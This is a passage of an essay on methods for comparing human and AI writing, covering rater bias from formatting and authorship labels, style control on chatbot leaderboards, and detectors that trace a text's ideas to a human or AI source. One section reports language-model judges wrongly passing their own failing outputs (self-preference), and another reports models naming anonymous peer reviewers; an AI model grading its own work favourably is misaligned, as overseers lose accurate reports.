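Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations again. They had professional translators choose between the human and machine versions, with ties allowed, for single sentences and for 55 whole articles of about eight sentences each. One group saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, meaning how well the translation conveyed it. The other saw only the English and judged fluency. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human translation this often:

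| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The 46% is statistically compatible with a tie, as Hassan and colleagues had found. The other three results significantly favor the human translators.

One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" every time. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences can't know that the name changes in the next. Showing isolated sentences changed no words and treated both translations alike, but it hid an advantage that only the human translation had. A style rewriter could also remove that advantage by using one name throughout, which would fix the machine's mistake before any judge saw it.

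Läubli and colleagues used different raters and a different scoring method from the Microsoft team, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because their own raters also found no difference in adequacy between human and machine translations of single sentences. The evidence is still modest. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If every rating were independent, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in adequacy about once in 70 tries, and as large as the one in fluency about once in six. The raters preferred the human translators' fluency even in single sentences, so rating sentences in isolation hid the human lead only on adequacy.

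### Typed and handwritten essays

In the early 1990s, the Educational Testing Service was preparing to offer a test for prospective teachers on computer as well as on paper. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Powers, Fowles and colleagues, 1994) examined whether the format would affect the scores. According to Education Week (1994), 32 examinees each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professionals then typed up the handwritten essays and copied out the typed ones by hand, keeping every error. Trained readers who didn't know the purpose of the study scored all the versions.

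On average, readers scored the handwritten essays significantly lower when they saw them typed, and the computer-written essays slightly higher when they saw them in handwriting. The researchers had expected handwriting to do worse. After they changed the readers' training and repeated the experiment, the gap between the formats was about 25% smaller. In an earlier report on the work, Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) call the remaining effects small "by most standards" and predict little if any effect on who would be certified.

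Russell and Tao (2004) found a larger effect in a replication, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*. They presented 60 handwritten eighth-grade essays in four formats, with possible scores from 4 to 20.

| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 15.30 |
| Typed, with errors kept | 14.02 |
| Typed, with spelling corrected | 14.83 |
| Typed in a font that looks like handwriting, with errors kept | 15.75 |

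Ordinary typing lowered the essays' scores by 1.28 points, nearly half a standard deviation, without changing what the students had written. This may be partly because typing makes mistakes easier to see. Russell and Tao (2004) describe another experiment in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, in which readers marked the errors in 30 essays. They found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in the typed versions and 4.7 in the handwritten ones. In interviews, raters also said they expected more of typed text, and some felt closer to the student when they saw the handwriting.

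Other studies mostly agree that markers score the handwritten version of an essay higher than the typed one. Lestari (2024), in *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?*, reviewed 47 studies of typed and handwritten exams. Those in which markers scored both versions of the same essay generally found this difference, though two found no difference of practical importance. An exception is Wolfe, Bolton and Feltovich's *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays from a Standardized Writing Assessment*, in which copies scored lower than originals, whether they were typed from handwriting or handwritten from type.

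This matters for normalization because the common format is often one that one side already uses. Russell and Haney (1997), in *Testing Writing on Computers*, randomly assigned middle-school students to write on paper or on a computer, then typed up the handwritten answers so that raters couldn't tell which were which. The answers written on a computer scored 0.94 standard deviations higher, but only the handwritten answers had changed format. In Russell and Tao's experiments, typing lowered the scores of handwritten essays by about 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations. If it did the same here, the as-written gap would have been roughly between half a standard deviation and almost nothing, though the students and tests were different. Similarly, when a language model rewrites human and AI texts into prose close to its own, the human texts change more, although this could just as well raise their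 scores.

Supporters of normalization could cite the same experiments, because raters who give identical words 15.3 in one format and 14.0 in another are plainly responding to appearances. But training the raters is another possible remedy. Russell and Tao taught four more raters about the effect, then had them score a few essays in both formats and discuss the differences. These raters went on to give the handwritten versions an average of 15.07 and the typed ones 15.22. Evaluators could try similar training with judges who are too easily impressed by polished AI prose, though a taste for polish may be harder to train away than a reaction to typing.

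### When judges recognize the source

The main objection to leaving texts alone is that judges may recognize the AI's style and reward or punish it. Experiments with false labels can show how much judges' beliefs about authorship matter. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's 1947 book, which tells the same anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They paired 30 of these versions, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4, and asked 556 people which passage in a pair better fitted a style such as "sonnet" or "Cockney".

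| Labels | How often readers chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels therefore changed the AI's share by 13.7 percentage points, enough to turn a near tie into a clear win.

Other experiments suggest a smaller penalty. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans studied reactions to creative writing by ChatGPT. Disclosing the AI's role lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments with 27,000 participants in 2023 and 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

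In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Their 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The labels did affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label.

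These two results are compatible. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points on Todasco and Cesare's scale, and their data are consistent with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. The average may also hide opposite reactions. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend stories labeled as human-written, but those with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference.

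Defenders of unedited texts can reply that evaluators don't have to prevent recognition if they can measure it, for example with Bang's index or with ratings. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 participants rate whether a human or a machine wrote each news text and, on a separate scale, whether the news was legitimate or fake. The participants couldn't reliably tell human from machine writing, so prejudice against AI would have had little effect on a comparison.

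If judges do recognize the source, a label experiment can show roughly how much it matters. Suppose that a share $r$ of readers correctly believe they know which passage is the AI's, that the rest believe the opposite, and that a belief has the same effect as a printed label. With Haverals and Martin's figures, the AI's share of the choices would be

$$r \times 47.8\% + (1 - r) \times 61.5\%$$

If half the readers are right, this gives the AI 54.7%, close to the 55.3% the researchers observed without labels. If three-quarters are right, it gives 51.2%. Even perfect recognition would lower the AI's share by only about 7 points compared with guessing. With an effect of this size, an AI that wins 65% of unedited comparisons is ahead even if prejudice helped it, but a human lead of 52% to 48% could be entirely due to prejudice against AI.

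The effect might be quite different for other judges. Suspecting that AI wrote a text probably affects scores less than seeing a label that says so, but professionals who fear that AI will replace them may mark down suspected AI texts more than casual readers do. The label experiment should therefore use the same kind of judges as the main evaluation. It is also better to ask judges who wrote each text after they have scored it, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for signs of AI. Even then, evaluators shouldn't estimate prejudice by comparing the scores of texts that judges thought were human with the scores of the rest, since a judge may have guessed "human" because the text was good.

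Measurement helps least when judges recognize nearly every AI text, as they did with the drug answers in Krichevsky and colleagues' study. The as-written gap then includes the full effect of any prejudice, and correcting for it depends entirely on the label experiment. Whether to correct for it depends on the purpose of the comparison. If patients would also recognize the AI's style and trust the answer less, their distrust affects how useful the answer is to them, but not whether the pharmacology is right.

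## The case for removing style effects in the analysis

Suppose judges compare an AI's answers with an expert's, and the AI's answers are usually longer. An evaluator can study how much the length helped without editing the answers. On some questions, both answers will be about the same length, and the votes on those questions show who wins when length can't help. On this view, evaluators should let judges see the texts as written, measure the style of each text, and then estimate what the scores would have been if the styles had been equal.

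Removing style effects in the analysis leaves the texts unchanged, so no rewriter can drop a caveat or fix a mistake before the judging. Analysts can also use the same votes to estimate the gap between human and AI work both as written and with style held equal, which they can't do with the reviews in the 2024 study of research ideas. The size of the correction depends on how judges behave, so if they don't care about bold type, the correction for it will be near zero. A critic who thinks the analyst picked the wrong features can rerun the analysis with different ones without collecting new judgments.

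### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The usual way to turn votes between pairs of chatbots, like those on Chatbot Arena, into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $\beta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in strength into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives 60% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

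Li and colleagues introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS being the research group that started the site. They added a term for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B))$$

Here $z$ is a measure of an answer's style, such as its length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that measure affects the votes. The computer estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. The adjusted ranking then uses only the $\beta$s, which is the same as assuming that $z_A = z_B$.

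LMSYS measured four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each has its own $\gamma$. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS also put the features on a common scale so that their $\gamma$s can be compared.

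The same method works for human and AI texts. In this made-up example, judges cast 1,000 votes choosing between an AI's answers and an expert's, and $z$ is a simple measure of length.

| | Votes | Votes for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer longer ($z_{\text{AI}} - z_{\text{human}} = 1$) | 800 | 500 (62.5%) |
| Equal length ($z_{\text{AI}} - z_{\text{human}} = 0$) | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 590 (59%) |

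Without the style term, the AI's lead in strength is $\ln(590/410) = 0.36$. With it, the AI trails the expert, because its lead based on the equal-length votes is $\ln(90/110) = -0.20$. For the votes on longer answers, this lead and $\gamma$ must add up to $\ln(500/300) = 0.51$, so $\gamma$ is 0.71. The AI wins 59% of the votes as written, but the model predicts that it would win 45% if every pair were equally long.

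That reversal is based on just 200 votes. The 95% confidence interval for the 45% runs from about 38% to 52%, so the reversal might be due to chance. With 2,000 votes between texts of equal length, the interval would shrink to about 43% to 47%. A big leaderboard can collect that many votes, but most comparisons of human and AI texts can't.

### Which rankings moved

In August 2024, the adjustment left ChatGPT-4o in first place but moved many models below it. Models can share a rank.

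| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first after the adjustment for style. The choice of features matters, since Gemini 1.5 Pro rose, fell or stayed in place depending on which ones the analysts adjusted for.

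Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. An answer one unit longer on the common scale would win an otherwise even match 56% of the time. Lists came next, at 0.031, which would raise the win rate by less than one percentage point. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the regression attributed some of length's effect to lists. The coefficient for length could likewise reflect something unmeasured.

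On another leaderboard, adjusting for style changed which model ranked first. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users compared answers during their ordinary chats. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the opponent's won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Before any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and GPT-5 Chat second. After an adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. Adjusting for length alone gave both models these same ranks.

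Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its six other rankings, which cover web development, images and video, have only one version each. LMArena released the code for the rankings, including the extension for style. LMArena's 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features.

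### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues did much the same for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. Their regression has three terms, for the two models, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. The length term levels off because extra words should matter less to the judge when an answer is already much longer than its rival. To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length term to zero, predict the result for each instruction and average the predictions. Unlike Chatbot Arena, which estimates one effect of length for all models, their regression estimates a separate effect for each model.

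The adjustment was tested by telling the same chatbots to be brief or detailed. GPT-4's raw win rate was 22.9% with brief answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also moved an older version of GPT-4 with short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard, and several open models with long answers down eight.

The adjustment also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase falls just short of statistical significance. This suggests that the adjustment mostly removes bias. But that ranking predates Arena's style control, and Arena voters also favor long answers, so the closer match may only mean that the GPT-4 judge favored length even more than people did.

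### Comparing outputs that are similar in style

Matching controls for style without the formula a regression needs for how style affects the score. The analyst sorts texts into groups with similar style and compares the sources within each group. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used this method to test whether style explains why model judges favor their own outputs.

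Their judges checked outputs against rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. On two benchmarks, a program can determine the right answer. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests for code. On the third, HealthBench, the criteria for medical conversations are often subjective, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference. They counted how often a judge passed an output on criteria it had failed, then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its average rate on those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench and 1.9% of other models', a ratio of 20.

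Some of that may be because a strong model's mistakes are subtle. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other four groups with data. Difficulty therefore explains part of the bias, but probably not most of it.

They also grouped outputs by length, with these average ratios across all twelve judges:

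| | Shortest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 3.12 | 2.66 | 5.32 |

On code, the bias is large in every group but the shortest, so differences in length can't fully explain it. On HealthBench, the bias is small and appears only in the longer half. The IFEval ratios are all compatible with no bias.

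Familiarity might also explain the bias. *Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. If judges rate their own outputs higher only because they are predictable, the bias should vanish when those outputs compete with equally predictable ones. Among the nine judges for which the researchers could calculate perplexity, the ratio in the most predictable quarter was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so familiarity doesn't fully account for the bias, at least on code.

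The other quarters are nearly useless for comparing the two sources, because judges' own outputs rarely have those levels of predictability. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.6 in the third quarter, with a confidence interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth.

The same nine judges overrated their own code when they recognized it as theirs (ratio 1.88) and somewhat underrated it when they didn't (ratio 0.72). Matching on length or perplexity doesn't reduce a judge's ability to recognize the source.

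### When the feature carries quality

In the made-up example, $\gamma$ was 0.71. Suppose that 0.30 of this came from useful facts in the longer answers and 0.41 from judges' preference for length itself. A fair correction would remove only the 0.41. The AI's strength relative to the expert would then be $-0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10$ on the 800 questions where it wrote more, so it would win 52.5% of those votes. With the 45% on the other 200, it would win 51% overall and lead again. The votes would look the same whether the facts contributed 0.30, 0.71 or nothing, so analysing these votes and lengths cannot show who deserved to win.

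This seems to be the most serious problem with the approach, and its users acknowledge it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Arena raises the same concern about positive sentiment.

Loading time is particularly awkward to adjust for. Scale AI found that users preferred slower answers and suggests that they may associate a wait with thoroughness. But some models are slow because they reason for longer before answering, and the versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Some of that drop could be a penalty for the extra reasoning that improved its answers.

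Dubois and colleagues showed how badly length adjustment can fail by attacking their own method. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. The simplest version of the length adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because nearly every bad answer was also short and the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a mild penalty on large length effects lowered the figure to 12.2%, more than three times the raw rate. A crude form of matching, which averaged the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the opponent's, did even worse, raising the score by 40.8 percentage points.

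An adjustment for length would give the same undeserved help to honest people who write two lines because they don't know the answer.

An experiment can isolate the effect of style better than a regression can. Researchers could pad some answers without adding information and measure how much the padding alone changes judges' scores. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting for this reason. Telling a model to be brief is a weaker test, because the model may leave out facts as well as words. GPT-4's brief answers still scored 8 points below its standard ones after the length adjustment, either because the adjustment was too weak or because the answers were worse, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

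### Unmeasured style and missing overlap

Chatbot Arena's original four features would miss the chatty tone of the person's answer about bread. The effect of any style feature the analyst doesn't measure stays in $\beta$, along with the quality of the content and any prejudice about the source. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study of drug queries, adjusting for length might remove the benefit of the chatbot's longer answers, but it would leave the effect of knowing who wrote each answer.

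Adding features helps only up to a point. A count of hedges or technical terms would capture more of the style, but also more of the content, and it would leave fewer human and AI texts that match on every feature.

Without such overlap, the analyst can't separate the effect of source from the effect of style. If the AI's answers in the made-up example had always been longer, only the first row of the table would exist. The analyst would know that $\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{human}} + \gamma = 0.51$, but any split between the AI's lead and $\gamma$ would fit equally well. Software may still report a particular split, based only on the form of the equation or a built-in penalty on large coefficients. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for AlpacaEval, which doesn't check whether each model has produced both long and short answers. The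 paper suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers where they are missing. This is easy with an AI but harder with human experts who have already finished their work.

Chatbot Arena partly avoids this problem because votes comparing other models also help to estimate $\gamma$. An evaluator could likewise estimate the effect of length from pairs of AI texts and apply it to human ones, if judges reward length equally in both. But judges might see length as padding in an AI text and as effort in a human one.

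The formula may also assume the wrong relationship between style and votes. If judges prefer 300 words to 100 but lose patience at 1,200, an analyst who fits a straight line mostly to short answers will lower the scores of the longest ones to correct for an advantage their length didn't give them. The style term is also zero when both texts have the same style, so the formula can't represent a same-style gap that varies with the shared style. The analyst can add a term for this, but estimating it requires even more votes.

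### How these failures compare with those of rewriting

Rewriting is better at dealing with features of style that nobody has measured. A full paraphrase changes grammar, tone and word choice together, so the evaluator doesn't have to list them. It also works when the human and AI texts don't overlap in style, since a rewriter can turn a chatty note into formal prose even if no human in the study wrote formally. And a careful rewriter can keep the extra facts in a longer answer, so the author still gets credit for them.

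An analyst who makes a bad adjustment only has to rerun the regression, but a rewriter's mistakes reach the judges. If the rewriter deletes the decisive experiment from a proposal, the evaluator has to repair the text and collect new reviews. Rewriting every text twice, so that both versions in a comparison carry the rewriter's habits, can cancel some of these mistakes but can't restore the deleted experiment. Evaluators can also build the correction into the judge, as with the style-aware judge in the benchmark SciStyleBench, but then they have to rely on the judge to distinguish style from content.

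Adjusting for length and formatting seems the better choice on a leaderboard with many thousands of votes, provided that the evaluator also publishes the unadjusted ranking. Adjustment helps much less in a study with a few dozen texts per side, where almost every human text is informal and almost every AI text is polished.

Evaluators can also rewrite the texts and then adjust for remaining style differences in the analysis. Si and colleagues, for instance, could have included length as a variable in their regression on the scores of the rewritten proposals. If the AI's lead on novelty had remained, length probably would not have explained it. If the lead had shrunk, they would still have had to find out whether the longer proposals contained more ideas.

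## Does rewriting hide the source?

Normalization can hide the source only if the rewriter changes the parts of the text that contain the clues, which might be in the prose or the ideas. One text in Desai and colleagues' December 2026 study of frontier models was a fable about a lantern and a firefly that a person had written from an AI's outline. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI, citing stock choices and an explicit moral, and the prose to a person, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

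When a language model rewrites human and AI texts into one style, both end up in AI prose but keep their original ideas. How well a judge can still tell them apart depends mainly on whether the human and AI ideas differ recognizably.

### Detecting ideas instead of prose

Rajendhran and colleagues designed IdeaLens to identify whether a human or an AI came up with a text's ideas, regardless of which wrote the words. Nobody has a large collection of texts labelled this way, so they started with about a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI, and assumed that whoever wrote each document also came up with its ideas. They then trained a model to predict Pangram's label from only a paraphrased outline of each document.

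One outline item from an op-ed about government bonds lists evidence including 4.1% unemployment and a $40 trillion national debt. The paraphrase replaces "unemployment" with "joblessness" but keeps both numbers. Because paraphrasing removes most of the original wording, the model has to learn the labels mainly from the documents' content.

As a control, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full texts of the same documents. It has the same base model and the same labels, so any difference in behavior must come from the outlines. These are average results over many benchmarks, except for the stories, which are a single set of 50:

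| | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts reworded by AI: labelled human | 94.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Stories that people wrote from AI plans: labelled AI | 68% | 0% | 8% |
| Texts entirely by AI: labelled AI | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Texts entirely by people: labelled AI | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

ProseLens and Pangram 4's results depend on who wrote the prose. They flag about half of the human texts that an AI reworded and almost none of the stories that people wrote from AI plans. IdeaLens's results depend mostly on who came up with the ideas, but it misses more of the texts that are entirely by AI.

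The result for the stories is the least certain. With 50 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 79%. Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because about a fifth of the outline items in the finished stories were the writers' own additions.

In another experiment, AI models wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. When the models got only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents. It flagged 78.9% when the plan gave the themes and the order of the parts, but only 23.6% when the plan also gave the content of each part. When the models had to follow the full outline and add nothing, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, while Pangram 4 flagged 92.4%. With plans taken from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged over 96% at every level of detail.

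The researchers tested the effect of rewriting most directly by running both kinds of detector on the same paraphrased outlines. They measured how often a random AI document gets a higher AI score than a random human one, where 50% is chance. Pangram 4 fell from 93.5% on the full documents to 73.3% on the paraphrased outlines, while IdeaLens scored 99.5% on those outlines. IdeaLens had an advantage because it had trained on outlines like these, but its score shows that the paraphrase left plenty of information about the source. Ordinary paraphrasing of the full documents also had little effect on IdeaLens, which gave the same verdict on 98.6% of 2,494 documents when the researchers paraphrased them sentence by sentence before extracting the outlines.

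Reducing a text to an outline discards all of its prose, which makes it about the most drastic normalization method in use. A detector can still usually identify which outlines came from people, which is a problem for normalization in general.

### What gives the ideas away

The clues to the source are in the content of the outline items, and their order hardly matters. Shuffling the items or removing the labels for their roles left IdeaLens almost as accurate as before, but with the roles alone it did little better than chance.

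Rajendhran and colleagues compared the items that IdeaLens scored as most human with those it scored as most AI. A typical human item, from a camera review, points out that the hatch for the battery and memory card can't be reached when the camera is on a tripod. A typical AI item, from a speaker review, praises "premium audio fidelity", which could apply to almost any speaker. AI items also tend to cite methods or numbers that a reader can't use or check, to claim more than their evidence supports, and to leave out costs and drawbacks.

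A rewriter can't remove these differences without breaking its instructions. It would have to delete the remark about the tripod from the human review, or invent a comparable drawback for the speaker.

The signal may also depend on which model wrote the text. IdeaLens detected 97% of stories from older models, but only 51% to 79% of stories from four models released after its training data ended. ProseLens also did worse on two of the four, so the problem isn't limited to ideas. Still, future models' ideas may be harder to tell from people's, or we may just need a newer detector.

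In *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues separate prose from ideas in peer reviews. They had six AI models produce several kinds of review based on 674 human ones. For one kind, a model extracted the main points of a human review, and a fresh copy of the model wrote a new review from those points without seeing the original wording. Detectors that did well at separating entirely human reviews from entirely AI ones often disagreed with each other about reviews that expressed human ideas in AI prose. This fits the results above but deserves less weight, because Rajendhran and colleagues excluded the dataset from their evaluation over data quality problems.

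### Why repeated paraphrasing gave a different result

*The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) found that paraphrasing a text makes its source harder to identify. The study started from 846 computer science papers published before ChatGPT. Language models extracted the research problem from each paper and proposed their own solution to it. A model then summarized each human and AI solution in three paragraphs, and models rewrote each summary four times. Each rewrite was a general paraphrase, a simplified version for non-experts, a brief summary or a detailed technical version, and no kind was used twice in a row.

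The researchers trained classifiers to tell the human ideas from the AI ones at each stage. They report F1, a score that combines how many of a classifier's calls are right with how many cases it finds. Guessing would score about 50. These are the results for the best classifier and the average of all twelve:

| | Summary | 1st rewrite | 2nd rewrite | 3rd rewrite | 4th rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
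| Best classifier at the summary stage | 92.3 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| Average | 87.2 | 72.9 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 57.5 |

The study reports an average decline of 25.4%. This figure appears to be in F1 points, averaged over the classifiers in the table and another set trained on all the stages together.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because their detectors were very different. Shahriar and colleagues used small language models and simple networks, with a dataset of fewer than 29,000 texts. IdeaLens was trained on 842,000 outlines and has a much larger base model. When Rajendhran and colleagues fitted a simple statistical classifier to the same outlines, it detected only 22.1% of AI texts, so a weak detector can miss a signal that a stronger one finds easily.

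The paraphrasing also differed. An IdeaLens outline typically has 12 to 16 items of about 30 words each, which leaves room for remarks like the one about the tripod. A three-paragraph summary that has been simplified and then briefly summarized has little room for them. Shahriar and colleagues report that the simplified style for non-experts contributed most to the decline, and this kind of rewrite is the most likely to drop technical details. IdeaLens also does worse when a rewrite loses content. On one set of machine paraphrases of AI texts, its detection rate fell from 82.9% to 58.4%. The texts it still detected had kept 84% of their outline items on average, while the ones it now missed had kept 34%.

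Text length probably matters less. IdeaLens detected 96.5% of AI documents from the full text and 91.4% from 500-word excerpts. But the summaries in the 2025 study may have been much shorter than 500 words, so length could still explain part of the gap.

Some of the early success in the 2025 study also came from wording. At the summary stage, even a simple classifier scored 77, and words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "intelligently" pointed to an AI. Later rewrites would have replaced many of these words without changing the ideas.

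One careful paraphrase probably removes much of the evidence of a text's source from the prose but little from the ideas, while repeated summarizing probably removes both. Asking a current frontier model to identify the source of the final rewrites would show how much of the evidence in the ideas disappeared.

### What frontier models can tell from one text

A judge can detect whether ideas came from an AI without special training. Desai and colleagues gave 72 general-purpose models one document at a time, without tools or examples, and asked how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from an AI. The table shows their accuracy on a sample of 860 documents.

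| Prose by | Ideas by | Fable 5.2, on prose | Fable 5.2, on ideas | IdeaLens, on ideas | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Person | AI | 100% | 98.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| AI | Person | 81.2% | 99.3% | 93.4% | 65.0% |

After a language model normalizes the texts, every text belongs in one of the two bottom rows. Fable 5.2 would recognize 89.2% of the AI ideas and 99.3% of the human ideas in such texts. By the formula from the placebo discussion, prejudice against AI would then shift the gap by 0.89 times the penalty for a suspected AI text. For the human reviewers in the physics study, the figure was about half.

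The 99.3% probably overstates how well the model would do after a full paraphrase. The researchers counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, and the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. This also helps explain why accuracy on prose was lowest in that row.

Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on the full collection of over 36,000 documents. Three other frontier models scored 89% to 90% on ideas in that collection, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. False alarms were rare. Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the prose of only one of 9,687 human documents to an AI.

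Many of the documents had been public for years, so the models might have remembered them from training. But accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. The strongest models also weren't relying much on dates. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they repeated the question.

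This ability is recent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about the prose 55% of the time and about the ideas 54% of the time (guessing would give 50%). GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75% and 80%, and Fable 5.2 reached 94% and 97%. A rewrite that hid the source from a model judge in 2024 may not hide it from a newer one.

Frontier models can also often tell which company's model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This ability matters when a model judges its own outputs.

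### Naming the author before and after a paraphrase

Identifying one person among millions is much harder than telling human writing from AI writing. If a judge can still identify the person after a rewrite, the rewrite has left a lot of information in the text about who wrote it.

Desai and colleagues used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public. An ethics board approved the work, and only the co-author who had helped run the conference handled the reviews. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

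Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on its familiarity with the reviewer. It identified none of the reviews by people whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar, and 76% of those by people whose names it rated as most familiar.

Both style and content helped identify the writer. On a different set of reviews, which journals had published with the reviewers' names, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. The topic alone was rarely enough. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

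The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name each text's author before and after the rewrite. Ranges in the table cover both models.

| | Original | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments (Opus 5.5) | 16.8% | 10.4% |
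| Stories (Argon) | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers (Opus 5.5) | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Accuracy at naming authors fell most for the private reviews, but only six people wrote these, four of whom also wrote the study, so the result may not be typical. It fell least for research papers, presumably because a paraphrase has to keep a paper's topic and methods, which are strong clues to who wrote it. Fable 5.2 was the best at naming authors from the originals, but the researchers didn't test it on the paraphrases, so the remaining risk of recognition may be higher than they measured.

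### How much content and style each contribute

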